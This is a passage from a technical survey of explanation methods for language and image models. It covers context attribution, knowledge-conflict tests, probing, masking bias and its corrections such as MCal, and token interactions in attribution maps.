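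The comparison covered four methods. ContextCite fits a linear model to the outputs under random masks, much like LIME, and AttriBoT computes leave-one-out scores. TracLLM searches through large blocks of text and then smaller ones, considering the effects of both removing a block and supplying it alone. TokenShapley compares vectors inside the network.

To find out whether a method ranked the segments in the same order before and after fine-tuning, they used rank-biased overlap:

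$$\text{RBO} = (1-\rho)\sum_{d\ge 1} \rho^{\,d-1} A_d$$

where $A_d$ is the share of segments that the top $d$ places of both rankings have in common. They set $\rho$ to 0.5, which gives half the weight to the first place alone. Identical rankings score 1. The results ranged from 0.34, for AttriBoT and TracLLM on Qwen3-8B, to 0.56, for ContextCite on Qwen3-32B. Two random rankings of six segments would score about 0.33 on average, so some of the methods hardly agreed with themselves at all.

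Trinh and colleagues count this as a failure, because a segment that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned the same fact. That standard is reasonable for finding the evidence for an answer but wrong for judging faithfulness, because once the weights contain the fact, the prediction depends less on the segment and a faithful score should fall. The scores of the three methods that hide text did shift downwards after fine-tuning, but a low score does not show that the segment is irrelevant.

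Fine-tuning may also not explain all of the disagreement. All six segments were chosen for the same question, so some probably repeat each other. For example, the segment that ContextCite ranked first for the original Qwen3-32B recovered 57% of the accuracy gained from the whole document on its own, but removing it from the document lost only 7% of that gain. Small changes could reorder segments with nearly equal scores, so a useful control would be to fine-tune another copy on unrelated texts and measure how much the rankings change.

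In a second experiment, Trinh and colleagues tested whether the scores can identify where the knowledge came from. Roughly, they used each method's scores to label high-scoring segments as new information and low-scoring ones as already in the weights. Guessing would be right half the time. The best result was 0.52, for TokenShapley on the Llama model, and the others were also close to 0.5.

The choice of questions partly explains this. Trinh and colleagues used only questions that the fine-tuned copy answered correctly without any text and the original model did not. The copy needs none of the segments to answer these questions, so a helpful segment should score low whether it comes from the separate collection or the fine-tuning texts. The labels are also less clear-cut than they seem, since a model may have learned facts in the "new" segments during pretraining.

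The experiment adds knowledge by fine-tuning, which is only a stand-in for pretraining on far more text. But the main difficulty is that a low score has at least two explanations, and comparing it with other scores from the same model does not distinguish between them. This is true however the model acquired the knowledge.

### Inputs that contradict the model

An analyst can separate pretrained knowledge from input content by making the two conflict, for example by writing in the prompt that the capital of Poland is London and then asking for the capital of Poland. If the model outputs "London", the answer came from the prompt, while "Warsaw" would have come from the weights.

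Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, ran this test on 31 models with 47,299 prompts about capitals and smaller sets about athletes, books, companies and languages. Larger models tended to give the memorized answer more often, but the results depended heavily on details of the prompt. Rephrasing the question changed the share of memorized answers by up to 95 percentage points (80 in the paper's abstract).

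Unrelated text also had large effects. When Fouilhé and colleagues put 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question, the share of answers that followed the prompt rose from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, an older open model. In some newer models, the same text lowered that share by as much as 39 percentage points. Analysts who replace a hidden document with an unrelated one can therefore change which source the model uses.

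A model that follows a prompt contradicting a fact may not know the fact, so any conflict test needs to check this first. Fouilhé and colleagues did so by asking for each fact without a contradiction. The smaller models could not name any book's author, so their acceptance of a false author is not evidence of how they weigh pretrained knowledge against the prompt.

Earlier conflict tests gave very different results. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares one study in which models gave their memorized answer 47% of the time with another in which they followed the prompt 96% of the time. It attributes the difference to the quality of the false evidence, since the first study only swapped a name in a passage, while the second supplied fluent text supporting the false claim. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*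 (2026) reports that the prompt is least likely to change a model's answer about facts that change over time or are disputed, which are often the facts users supply documents for.

Conflict tests can therefore show which source prevails under particular conditions. They are less useful for explaining ordinary predictions, where the document and the weights usually agree. A model that outputs "Warsaw" rather than "London" in a conflict test might still copy "Warsaw" from a document that contains it.

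### Reading the source from internal states

A probe avoids the contradiction. It is a small classifier that uses a model's internal vectors to make a prediction, here whether an answer came from the text or from the weights. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, built training examples in which only one source was available. For each Wikipedia passage, they checked whether a model could complete a fact without the passage. If it could, they removed the name in question from the passage, so the model had to recall it. Otherwise, they left the name in, so the model had to read it.

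They did this for three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and trained separate probes for each. The best probes reached an F1 score of 0.96, and linear probes were 92% to 99% accurate on two other sets of questions. Part of this success comes from the wording of the passages. Classifiers that received the text instead of internal vectors still scored 0.65 to 0.67, because passages about well-known facts tend to use different words.

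A harder test paired questions that the model could answer from memory with paragraphs that contained the correct answer in an unrelated context. The linear probe's score fell to 0.724, and the score of a more complex probe, a small neural network, fell to 0.541, hardly better than guessing. The probes seem to respond partly to whether the answer appears in the text. Alternatively, the model may have taken the answer from the unrelated paragraph. Nobody knows the true source in these cases, so the test cannot show which explanation is correct.

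The same uncertainty affects the most interesting result, that the linear probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the text when both the text and the weights contained the answer. Brink and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the probe detects more than whether the model knows the fact. But the harder test suggests that the probe responds to the answer being in the text, which was true in all these cases. The training examples also included no cases where both sources contained the answer. The figure is a plausible estimate of what the models did, but there is no known correct answer to check it against.

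Still, of these approaches, only probes can classify a single ordinary prediction without changing the prompt. They require access to the model's internal vectors and a new probe for every model. To test a classification, the analyst could alter the vectors along the direction the probe uses and see whether the model's answer changes.

### Pretraining without names

The third approach keeps the knowledge out of the weights from the start. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced names in the pretraining text with numbered placeholders such as "PERSON184". They trained pairs of models with the same design and amount of data, one on the original text and one on the anonymized version. These pairs approximate the two columns of the Budapest table.

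Without supporting text, a model with 1.7 billion parameters answered 34.7% of a set of factual questions correctly after normal pretraining and 3.9% after anonymized pretraining. With supporting text, it answered 43.2% correctly after normal pretraining and 48.5% after anonymized pretraining. The anonymized model could evidently still use information in its input, although it had much less factual knowledge from pretraining.

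The drop to 3.9% is weaker evidence that the model lacks knowledge than it appears to be. Cohen and colleagues also replace the names in the questions with placeholders, because the model has learned to work with them. Without a text, a model can't answer where "PERSON1" was born, whatever its weights contain. The placeholders may also make reading easier, since they show which words are names and what type of name each one is.

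Masking names also fails to remove some pretrained knowledge. The software missed 10% to 13% of the names, and Cohen and colleagues deliberately kept numbers and dates. A description such as "the 44th President" can identify a person without a name. The model also keeps its general knowledge of how the world works, and a classifier may depend on that more than on facts about particular people.

Their largest model has 3 billion parameters, and no model was pretrained on more than 20 billion tokens. Fouilhé and colleagues report 36 trillion pretraining tokens for Qwen3, so training an anonymized twin of such a model would be expensive. Even an exact twin would be a different network and may have learned to read documents differently. If the normal model answers a question without the document and its twin does not, the normal model probably learned the fact from pretraining text that included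 names. If both answer correctly with the document, the normal model may have read the answer there or recalled it from pretraining.

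## How does partial masking distort the prediction itself?

Partial masking can change a classifier's label even when the review still contains all the evidence the classifier needs. A wrong label is unsurprising after full masking, which removes all the evidence. Sridhar and colleagues describe a transformer that correctly labelled a brain scan "tumor" but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the picture, although the tumor was still visible.

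Missingness bias is a systematic shift in predictions caused by the masking itself, on top of any effect of the lost information. This shift distorts the token scores. Suppose every mask token makes a review look slightly more negative to a film classifier. In a positive review, even "the" gets a positive score, because hiding it lowers the probability of "positive". In a negative review, the score of "awful" comes out too low, because the mask token that replaces it also counts as a sign of a negative review. One mask token may have little effect, but LIME hides about half the words at a time, so the shifts can add up.

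### Measuring the shift in labels

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the discussion of full masking. If $p_c$ is the share of unmasked texts that the model gives label $c$, and $q_c$ is the share of masked texts, it equals

$$D_{KL} = \sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

Suppose a classifier labels 500 of 1,000 reviews positive, and 800 after an analyst hides half the words in each. The KL divergence of the masked label distribution from the original is $0.8\ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.5)$, or about 0.19. If the classifier labeled 550 reviews positive after masking, the divergence would be only 0.005.

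The formula compares totals, so it misses errors that cancel out. If 200 positive reviews turn negative and 200 negative ones turn positive, the divergence is zero.

A sensible reaction to masking can also register as bias. For example, a filter for abusive comments might flag a comment only if an insult is visible. In its test set, half the comments contain exactly one insult and the rest contain none. If an analyst hides each word with 50% probability, half the insults disappear and the share of flagged comments falls from 50% to 25%. The divergence is 0.13, although the filter reacted only to the missing insults. Even an ideal filter would get this result, because only a third of the comments without a visible insult were abusive, so "harmless" is still the best label for them.

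### Image classifiers

Jain and colleagues compared two kinds of image classifier. The first, ResNet-50, is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across a picture and therefore needs a color at every point. To hide parts of a photograph from it, they painted squares black. The second, a vision transformer, treats each square as a token, so they could drop the hidden tokens. The remaining tokens kept their position information.

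Once Jain and colleagues had blacked out a quarter of the picture, ResNet's predictions mostly had little to do with what remained. Its labels changed quickly even when they removed the least relevant squares first. The vision transformer usually kept its label, and when the label changed, the new one was usually related to the old one.

Masking also made ResNet's explanations less reliable. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight different colors for the hidden squares, and the resulting explanations agreed little more than random ones would. Hiding the regions LIME ranked highest changed ResNet's label about as often as hiding random regions, but for the transformer, hiding its own top-ranked regions changed the label much faster than hiding random ones. Retraining ResNet on photographs with half the squares missing largely solved the problem, while the same retraining made little difference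 to the transformer.

The pattern of the masked areas can affect a prediction more than the content they hide. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) found that blacking out random squares harmed ResNet-50's predictions more than blacking out the most relevant regions first. They attribute this to the pattern of scattered squares, which looks like a maze or a crossword puzzle.

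Later results were less favorable to vision transformers. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) measures changes in the predicted probabilities, not just in the labels. Most ways of hiding squares worked well when less than 25% of the picture was missing. Beyond that, the predictions moved steadily away from the originals unless the transformer had extra training on incomplete pictures. In Sridhar and colleagues' tests on chest X-rays, blocking attention to the hidden squares reduced the divergence only from 0.170 to 0.150.

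Leave-one-out tests are less exposed to this problem. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) check whether a model relies on things like watermarks or the background by dropping one of 196 tokens at a time, which leaves more than 99% of the picture in place.

### How much of this applies to text?

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, studied the problem in BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for film reviews and sentence pairs. They hid 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and compared five ways of replacing them. The same tokens were hidden for each method, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the replacement.

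Mask tokens and blocked attention worked best. For BERT on film reviews, zero embeddings were up to 10.5 percentage points less accurate than mask tokens. For RoBERTa, deletion was up to 4.7 points less accurate than blocked attention. Blocked attention is closer than deletion to dropping image tokens, which also worked well. Both leave the positions of the remaining tokens unchanged, whereas deleting a word shifts the positions of the later words.

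BERT and RoBERTa learned to handle mask tokens in pretraining, but fine-tuning can undo this. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) fine-tuned RoBERTa on 16 datasets. On fully masked texts, the classifiers fine-tuned in the ordinary way did worse than a rule that always picks the most common label. A classifier that handled missing words properly should do at least as well.

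Madsen and colleagues also checked partly masked texts by comparing the vectors inside the network with those from a reference set of texts. Ordinary classifiers often failed this test. One exception was the classifier trained on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions. BoolQ's training set is fairly small, so the researchers suspect that RoBERTa had not completely lost its ability to handle the mask token.

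### Filling the gaps with real words

One remedy is to fill the gaps with likely words so that the masked text looks normal. Pham and colleagues found that using BERT's guesses improved LIME's scores, but Hase and colleagues found that averaging over BERT's replacements was regularly more than 10 points less accurate than the best method. A possible reason is that when BERT replaces 80% of a sentence, the result may be fluent but mean something else, which gives the classifier new evidence instead of less evidence.

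The replacement can also restore what the analyst wanted to hide. Balasubramanian and Feizi give the example of a picture of a dog with its snout hidden, which a model that fills in the missing part may draw again. Similarly, if "loved" is masked in a review, BERT may fill in the same word.

### Training on masked texts

Another remedy is to include masked texts in fine-tuning. Hase and colleagues gave the classifier each training text twice with the same label, once complete and once with only 5% to 50% of its tokens visible. This made the classifiers up to 22.9 points more accurate on masked texts and almost eliminated the differences between replacements. Accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets.

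Madsen and colleagues masked half of the texts in each training batch, with a random masking rate between 0 and 100% for each text. Training took up to about twice as long, but performance on unmasked texts did not drop. On fully masked texts, the classifiers now matched the rule that always picks the most common label.

Madsen and colleagues call a model trained with masking "faithfulness measurable" because an analyst can test an explanation by masking the highest-scoring tokens step by step and comparing the effect with that of random masking. On film reviews, the average gap in accuracy between the two was 52 points for leave-one-out scores and 12 points for a simple gradient method. They did not run this test on ordinary classifiers, where they consider it invalid, so the experiment is not direct evidence that masked training makes leave-one-out scores more faithful.

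### An explanation of a changed model

Training on masked texts has a drawback. Hase and colleagues point out that if an analyst hides words and an existing classifier's output changes, the hiding clearly caused the change. But if training had included masked texts, the output would come from "a different model".

They still recommend this training because otherwise the scores depend partly on chance. Suppose a classifier rates single words. A word's score is the classifier's output for that word minus its output for a mask token, which never appeared in fine-tuning. If one training run happens to give the mask token 0.20 and another gives it 0.70, a word that both classifiers rate at 0.60 scores 0.40 with the first and −0.10 with the second.

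Masked training reduces this randomness, but it can also change which words the classifier uses. Suppose a classifier relies only on "loved" in "Anna loved this wonderful film". Masked training often hides "loved", so the classifier learns to use "wonderful" as well. "Loved" may then get a leave-one-out score near zero, which is correct for the new classifier but wrong for the old one.

Hase and colleagues also searched for the words whose removal lowered the classifier's confidence most. On BoolQ, removing the words found by random search lowered confidence by an average of 56 points in ordinary classifiers, but only 32 points in classifiers trained on masked texts. The smaller drop may mean that masked training removed missingness bias or that the classifiers learned to rely on more words, but these results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

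If the new classifier replaces the old one, its explanations apply to the model in use. Madsen and colleagues therefore want developers to deploy the same model they measure.

If the original has to stay in use, an analyst can train a copy to imitate it on masked inputs and explain the copy. *Gnothi Seauton* (2024) does this for transformers including BERT, starting from the classifier's own weights. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* shows what an ideal copy $g$ would output:

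$$g(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x) \mid x_S\right]$$

For a masked input, the ideal copy outputs the original model's average prediction over all inputs that contain the visible part $x_S$. This gives masked predictions a clear meaning, but it can also credit words that the original ignores. Suppose the original film classifier ignores "Omar", but reviews that mention Omar usually also contain "loved". When "loved" is hidden, the ideal copy gives a higher probability of "positive" if "Omar" is visible, because "Omar" makes the hidden "loved" more likely.

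### MCal corrects the output

Sridhar and colleagues' method, MCal, keeps the classifier's weights fixed and corrects only its logits. If $z$ is the list of logits for a masked text $x'$, the corrected logits are

$$u = Wz + b$$

where $W$ is a matrix and $b$ is a list of constants. For a question with four possible answers, they contain 20 numbers in total. MCal fits them to pairs of complete and masked texts by minimizing

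$$\mathcal{L}(W,b) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')}\left[\ln\sum_k e^{u_k} - u_y\right]$$

where $y$ is the label that the classifier predicted for the complete text $x$. The loss is small if the corrected output for the masked text gives that label a high probability.

The loss is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum. Because the logits $z$ are fixed, $u$ is a linear function of $W$ and $b$ plus a constant. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex, and it stays convex after subtracting the linear term $u_y$ and averaging over texts. Fitting took at most five seconds in the reported runs.

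The bias usually grows with the number of hidden words, so Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each masking rate, such as 10% or 20%. An analyst then uses the correction for the rate closest to that of the text.

They tested MCal on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two sets of multiple-choice medical questions, MedQA and MedMCQA. They replaced up to 90% of the words with the string "UNKWORDS" and measured the divergence, averaged over masking rates:

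| Remedy | MedQA | MedMCQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.161 | 0.189 |
| Deleting the words | 0.150 | 0.259 |
| Blocking attention | 0.027 | 0.140 |
| Fine-tuning on masked questions | 0.170 | 0.152 |
| MCal | 0.0009 | 0.009 |

If four answers were equally common, a divergence of 0.161 would mean, for example, that masking raises the share of one answer from 25% to about 52%. A divergence of 0.0009 would mean a rise to only about 27%.

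MCal had an advantage in the comparison with fine-tuning because it used a separate correction for each masking rate, while the fine-tuned model had to handle all rates. When MCal used a single correction for all rates, it usually did worse than fine-tuning.

A low divergence also does not show that the corrected predictions are good. A program that ignored the questions and picked answers at random with the original frequencies would have a divergence of about zero. Accuracy is a useful additional check. In Sridhar and colleagues' tests, it was similar with and without MCal, so most of the improvement was in how often the model chose each answer.

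### Can MCal hide a real loss of evidence?

MCal's target is the original label, whether the masked prediction changed because of the mask tokens or because the decisive word was missing. For example, suppose the filter for abusive comments gives a comment a 0.98 probability of being abusive if an insult is visible and 0.02 otherwise, regardless of how many other words are hidden.

All masked comments without a visible insult then have the same logits, so MCal has to give them all the same output. The output that minimizes the loss is the share of these comments that the filter flagged before masking:

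| Masking rate | Corrected output if half of all comments are abusive | Corrected output if 90% are abusive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.89 |

If half of all comments are abusive and the analyst hides only the insult in a ten-word comment, the output still falls to 0.09, so the insult keeps a high score. If 90% are abusive and the analyst hides half the words, the output is 0.82 even though no insult is visible. MCal can therefore obscure a real loss of evidence, especially when one label is very common and many words are missing.

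The corrected score of 0.82 is a good estimate of how likely the filter was to flag the complete comment. But it is a poor guide to what the filter relies on, because the filter outputs 0.02 when no insult is visible. An analyst who wants to know this should also look at the uncorrected scores.

An advantage of MCal over training a copy of the classifier is that MCal can't learn to use a word like "Omar" if that word never affects the original classifier's logits, because it receives only those logits and the masking rate.

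Using labels instead of probabilities as targets causes another problem. If the classifier gives a complete text a 0.60 probability of being positive, MCal's target is the label "positive". Sridhar and colleagues also fit a correction at a masking rate of zero, where the target is always the label with the highest logit. Multiplying all the logits by a larger number then always lowers the loss, so there is no best correction, and longer fitting only makes the output more confident. Using the original probabilities as the target would avoid this. The loss would still be convex, and at a masking rate of zero the best correction would leave the output unchanged.

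Sridhar and colleagues' tests of explanations do not show whether MCal hides real losses. On brain scans, the classifier's confidence fell less with MCal both when they kept only the highest-scoring regions and when they removed those regions, and they count both results as improvements. But a correction that always returned the original prediction would get a perfect result on both tests, even though it would give every region a score of zero.

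Applying MCal to GPT-4o-mini on a question about the side effects of cancer drugs raised the LIME score of "hematuria" (blood in the urine) and lowered that of "suprapubic" (above the pubic bone). The new scores look more sensible medically, which makes them more plausible but not necessarily more faithful.

### A correction that keeps the order of the labels

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, warn that arbitrary changes to a model's output can distort the behavior an analyst wants to explain. Their method, ReCalX, divides all logits by a positive number, the temperature, before the softmax. It fits a separate temperature for each range of masking rates, using the true labels. A higher temperature makes the model less confident but never changes which label has the highest probability. ReCalX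 therefore cannot correct a shift towards one label, which is the main problem MCal addresses.

Temperature scaling can also shrink the effect of real evidence. If half of the comments are abusive and half of the words are hidden, the filter labels 75% of the comments correctly, so the best temperature makes it 75% confident in every label. The probability of "abusive" becomes 0.75 with a visible insult and 0.25 without one. The insult's effect therefore falls from 0.96 to 0.50, compared with about 0.67 under MCal.

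Decker and colleagues also show how a bad prediction on a fully masked text can distort scores for partly masked ones. They measure the value of a set of visible words $S$ by how much it lowers the model's average loss compared with full masking, and split this value into three parts:

$$v(S) = D_{KL}\left(P_Y \,\|\, f_\varnothing\right) + I(f_S, Y) - CE(f_S)$$

Here $P_Y$ denotes the true class frequencies, $f_\varnothing$ is the output on a fully masked text, and $f_S$ is the output when only $S$ is visible. $I(f_S, Y)$ is the information $f_S$ contains about the true label $Y$, and $CE(f_S)$ measures how far its predicted probabilities are from the actual frequencies.

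The first term does not depend on $S$. If 80% of reviews are positive but the classifier gives fully masked reviews a 0.40 probability of being positive, the term equals about 0.33. Words that reveal nothing about the label would then get a value of 0.33 just for bringing the output back to 0.80.

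## Why does partial masking give scattered peaks?

Partial masking can produce scattered peaks, which are high scores on separate tokens instead of on a few coherent spans. For example, Berman and colleagues ran LIME on a sequence of 250 tokens, each six bases long, whose phylum their DNA classifier had identified correctly. The scores were a mix of positive and negative, and even the tokens scoring above 0.5 were "very much spread out".

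This is one illustration, so it does not show how often LIME gives such maps. LIME took an average of 26 seconds per sequence and taxonomic rank, so checking all 103,638 test sequences at three ranks, one after another, would take about three months.

### How scattered is a map?

A simple measure is the number of runs, meaning unbroken stretches of tokens with scores above a threshold. Another is the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring scores:

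$$TV = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} |a_i - a_{i+1}|$$

Here are two invented maps of ten tokens:

| Map | Scores | Runs above 0.5 | Total variation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compact | 0, 0, 0, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Scattered | 0, 0.6, 0, 0, 0.6, 0, 0, 0.6, 0, 0 | 3 | 3.6 |

The number of runs depends on the threshold, and the total variation doubles if all the scores double. To compare two maps fairly, an analyst can count the runs among the same number of top-scoring tokens in each, and divide each map's total variation by its highest score.

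If the $k$ highest scores in a text of $n$ tokens were placed at random, they would form an average of $k(n-k+1)/n$ runs of adjacent tokens. For the top 30 of 250 tokens, that is about 27 runs, compared with one run if all 30 were adjacent.

Berman and colleagues' own method produced masks with an average of 3.35 runs. However, they trained the network that makes these masks to keep total variation low, so the small number does not show that the classifier uses only three or four regions.

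### Redundant evidence

Suppose a DNA sequence contains the same pattern near its start and near its end, and either copy is enough for the classifier to make its prediction. Leave-one-out scores are then close to zero at both places, as they were for "loved" and "wonderful", so the map misses the main evidence and its highest scores go to tokens elsewhere with minor effects. Shapley values divide the credit between the two copies, so their map is scattered, with one peak near each end of the sequence.

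Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, found what looks like redundancy in Laya, an open transformer that chooses between options described in text. Given a Portuguese request meaning "notify me about the events in my calendar", Laya chose the option for setting a calendar entry with a probability of 0.9999, and deleting any single word did not change this. But in a question about the time difference between California and New York, the word "horária" (the "time" in "time difference") accounted for 0.995 of a probability of 0.997.

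Brom attributes the calendar result to redundant words, but another possible explanation is that this version of Laya favored the calendar option even with no input. It had been fine-tuned on data in which some options were more common than others. With no input, it picked the most common of the five available options in 66% of cases, compared with 15% before fine-tuning. The baseline prediction would show whether it favored the calendar option here.

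Some researchers want redundant text to score zero. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, score each part of a prompt by the information it adds once the rest is known:

$$\Delta_i = I(C_i;\, \hat{T} \mid C_{\setminus i})$$

Here $C_i$ is one part of the prompt, $C_{\setminus i}$ is everything else, and $\hat{T}$ is the model's prediction for the next token. If an instruction appears twice, each copy scores zero because the other contains the same information.

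This stops a statement from gaining importance through repetition, but it can also hide the instruction the model followed. Sengupta and colleagues give the example of a person who gets the same directions to a café from two people. They want the first person to get most of the credit and the second almost none, but their formula gives both zero if the directions are identical. They also state that adding redundant text leaves the scores of the original parts unchanged, but an exact copy reduces the original's score to zero. A map based on this formula would peak at whatever the prompt mentions only once.

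### Tokens that work together

Tokens whose effects depend on each other can also be far apart. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" changes the classifier's output from positive to negative. Methods that score single words give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", although "fails" is negative on its own. The scores would make more sense if the map showed that the two words affect the output together.

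In this sentence they are next to each other, but a review might introduce a sarcastic tone in its first line and praise the film in its last. A map of single-token scores would then have two separate peaks.

SPEX searches for such combinations by writing the output as a sum over sets of tokens:

$$f(m) = \sum_k (-1)^{\langle m,k\rangle} F(k)$$

where $m$ records which tokens are visible, $k$ is a set of tokens and $F(k)$ is the size of that set's effect. The sign is positive if an even number of the tokens in $k$ are visible and negative if the number is odd. A text of 250 tokens has $2^{250}$ such sets, but SPEX assumes that only a few have large effects and chooses its masks so that these can be identified. With the settings in the paper, this takes about 30,000 runs for 250 tokens.

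Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on a sentiment classifier and on a language model that answered questions. SPEX reproduced the models' outputs for randomly masked inputs up to about 20% better than methods that score single features.

Pairs may be enough for short texts. Brom ran Laya on every combination of visible words, dividing any text with more than eight words into eight spans. A formula with one term per word or span and one per pair explained a median of 86% to 93% of the variation in the log-odds, depending on the model version and language. It is unclear whether this holds for 250 tokens, which form 31,125 pairs. *ProxySPEX* (2025) offers some support for starting with small sets, because it found that large interactions in language models usually come with important smaller ones among the same features.

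In *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*, Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) tested whether masking selected pairs of features hurts a model more than masking random pairs. Each model took two inputs, either a text and an image or two images of the same phone screen. The researchers used an attribution method to pick the top 10% of features from each input, paired these across the two inputs, and ranked the pairs by how strongly the features worked together (synergy) or could replace each other (redundancy). They then masked 5% of the pairs.

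| Task and ranking | No masking | Random pairs | Top-ranked pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film genres, synergy | 0.679 | 0.570 | 0.560 |
| Film genres, redundancy | 0.679 | 0.614 | 0.593 |
| Phone screens, synergy | 0.548 | 0.514 | 0.480 |
| Phone screens, redundancy | 0.548 | 0.524 | 0.517 |
| Hate speech, synergy | 0.700 | 0.680 | 0.680 |
| Hate speech, redundancy | 0.700 | 0.684 | 0.675 |

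The numbers are F1 scores for film genres and accuracies for the other tasks. Kim and colleagues' rankings had no advantage for synergy in hate speech and an advantage of 0.7 to 3.4 percentage points elsewhere, though they describe the advantage as consistent. They trained one model per task, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The accuracies for phone screens are consistent with a test set of 292 examples. If so, a difference of 0.7 points comes from two screens.

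Their redundancy score can also be high for features that aren't redundant. It compares the effect of revealing both features with the larger of their separate effects, and it is high when these effects are similar. Suppose one word raises the probability by 0.42 and another does nothing. Revealing both also raises it by 0.42, so this pair scores as high as two words that can replace each other. Using the smaller of the separate effects would avoid this.

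Brom gives better evidence that pairwise tests can find redundancy. It trained Laya on data with invented words that could replace each other, then used a pairwise version of the Shapley value to recover the relationship, with an F1 score of 0.90. This worked even with probabilities rounded to two decimals.

### Words and patterns split over several tokens

A tokenizer may split a rare surname into four pieces. If the analyst hides one, the model can often recognize the name from the other three, just as BERT could guess "hot" in "hot air balloons". Most of the pieces then get low scores, even if the name as a whole decides the label. A piece that distinguishes the name from similar ones may still get a high score, producing an isolated peak on a fragment that means nothing to a reader.

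This is harder to notice in DNA. The classifier's tokenizer starts a new token every six bases, regardless of where a biologically meaningful pattern begins. A pattern of 20 bases therefore covers four or five tokens, some of them only partly. Hiding one token removes at most six of the 20 bases, and the classifier may still recognize the pattern from the rest.

For text, the analyst can hide all pieces of a word together. For DNA, the analyst could delete the first base and add one at the end, which shifts every token boundary by one base. A peak that marks a real pattern should stay near the same bases, while one that moves far away probably depends on where the tokenizer cut the sequence. The shift replaces nearly every token, so the analyst should first check that the classifier's prediction has not changed.

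### Why attention does not simply add up

LIME describes the output as a sum of separate contributions from each token. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, proved that certain transformers cannot work this way. In an additive model, the log-odds are

$$F(t_1,\dots,t_n) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(t_i)$$

where $b$ is a constant and $w_i(t_i)$ is the weight of token $t_i$ at position $i$. The proof compares texts that repeat one word, such as "perfect" and "perfect perfect":

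1. Both texts contain only identical tokens, so all their value vectors are the same.
2. Attention weights add up to 1, so attention returns an average of the value vectors. The average of identical vectors is the same vector, however many there are.
3. The layer therefore produces the same vector for both texts, and so does every later layer.
4. The log-odds are the same for both texts. In an additive model they would differ by the weight of the second "perfect", so that weight would have to be zero.

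The proof assumes that the transformer has no position embeddings and treats the CLS token like any other token, but real BERT models do not meet these conditions. With a separate CLS token, for example, five copies of "perfect" draw more attention away from the CLS token than one copy, so the average can change with the length of the text. Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of realistic size still could not use position embeddings to become additive for all possible texts, but this is an estimate of the network's capacity, not part of the proof.

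Their experiments used unmodified models. They trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on artificial texts in which every word added a fixed amount to the log-odds, such as 1.5 for "perfect". The models still gave almost the same output however often "perfect" appeared, while simple networks without attention learned the additive rule well. One BERT model gave these log-odds:

| Text | Log-odds from BERT |
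| --- | --- |
| perfect | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 2.5 |
| worst | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −2.5 |
| worst perfect | 0.0 |

The first two rows imply that a second "perfect" adds nothing. In an additive model, "worst perfect" would then have the same log-odds as "worst", −2.6 rather than 0.

Leemann and colleagues propose a formula called SLALOM that gives each token two numbers, a value $v$ and an importance $s$:

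$$F(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}$$

A token's value is the log-odds it would produce alone, and its importance determines its share of the average. If "perfect" has a value of 2.5 and "worst" a value of −2.6, and they are equally important, "worst perfect" gets −0.05, close to BERT's 0.

This kind of averaging can produce a speckled map. Under SLALOM, deleting token $i$ lowers the log-odds by

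$$\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\left(v(t_i) - F(t)\right)$$

If an input has ten equally important words, two with a value of 4 and eight with a value of 0, the log-odds are 0.8. The two positive words score 0.36 each, but the neutral words score −0.09 each, because deleting a neutral word leaves a larger share for the positive words. The map then shows eight words as evidence against the label, although none of them has a negative value. A similar effect may explain some of the negative tokens in the DNA map.

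The theorem covers all texts of all lengths, while LIME fits only masked versions of one text, so the theorem does not prove that every LIME map is wrong. If the analyst replaces hidden words with mask tokens, the length stays the same and the argument about repeated words no longer applies. A one-layer model with equal attention to all tokens and a linear output would then be exactly additive, because revealing a given word always changes the average by the same amount.

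In practice, additive scores seem worse at predicting outputs than at ranking words. When Leemann and colleagues deleted up to ten random tokens, SLALOM predicted the change in output with up to 70% less squared error than the next-best method. But when they added words back to a text in order of their scores, SHAP did as well on average as the best version of SLALOM.

### Sampling noise

A classifier with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same masked input. LIME's scores are still noisy because they depend on which random masks LIME draws. Redundancy, interactions and the averaging in attention make the output differ from LIME's linear formula, and these differences act like random errors in the fit.

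Suppose LIME draws $m$ masks for a text of $n$ tokens, hides each token half the time and gives all masks equal weight. If the typical difference between the output and the linear formula is $\sigma$, the standard error of a token's score is about

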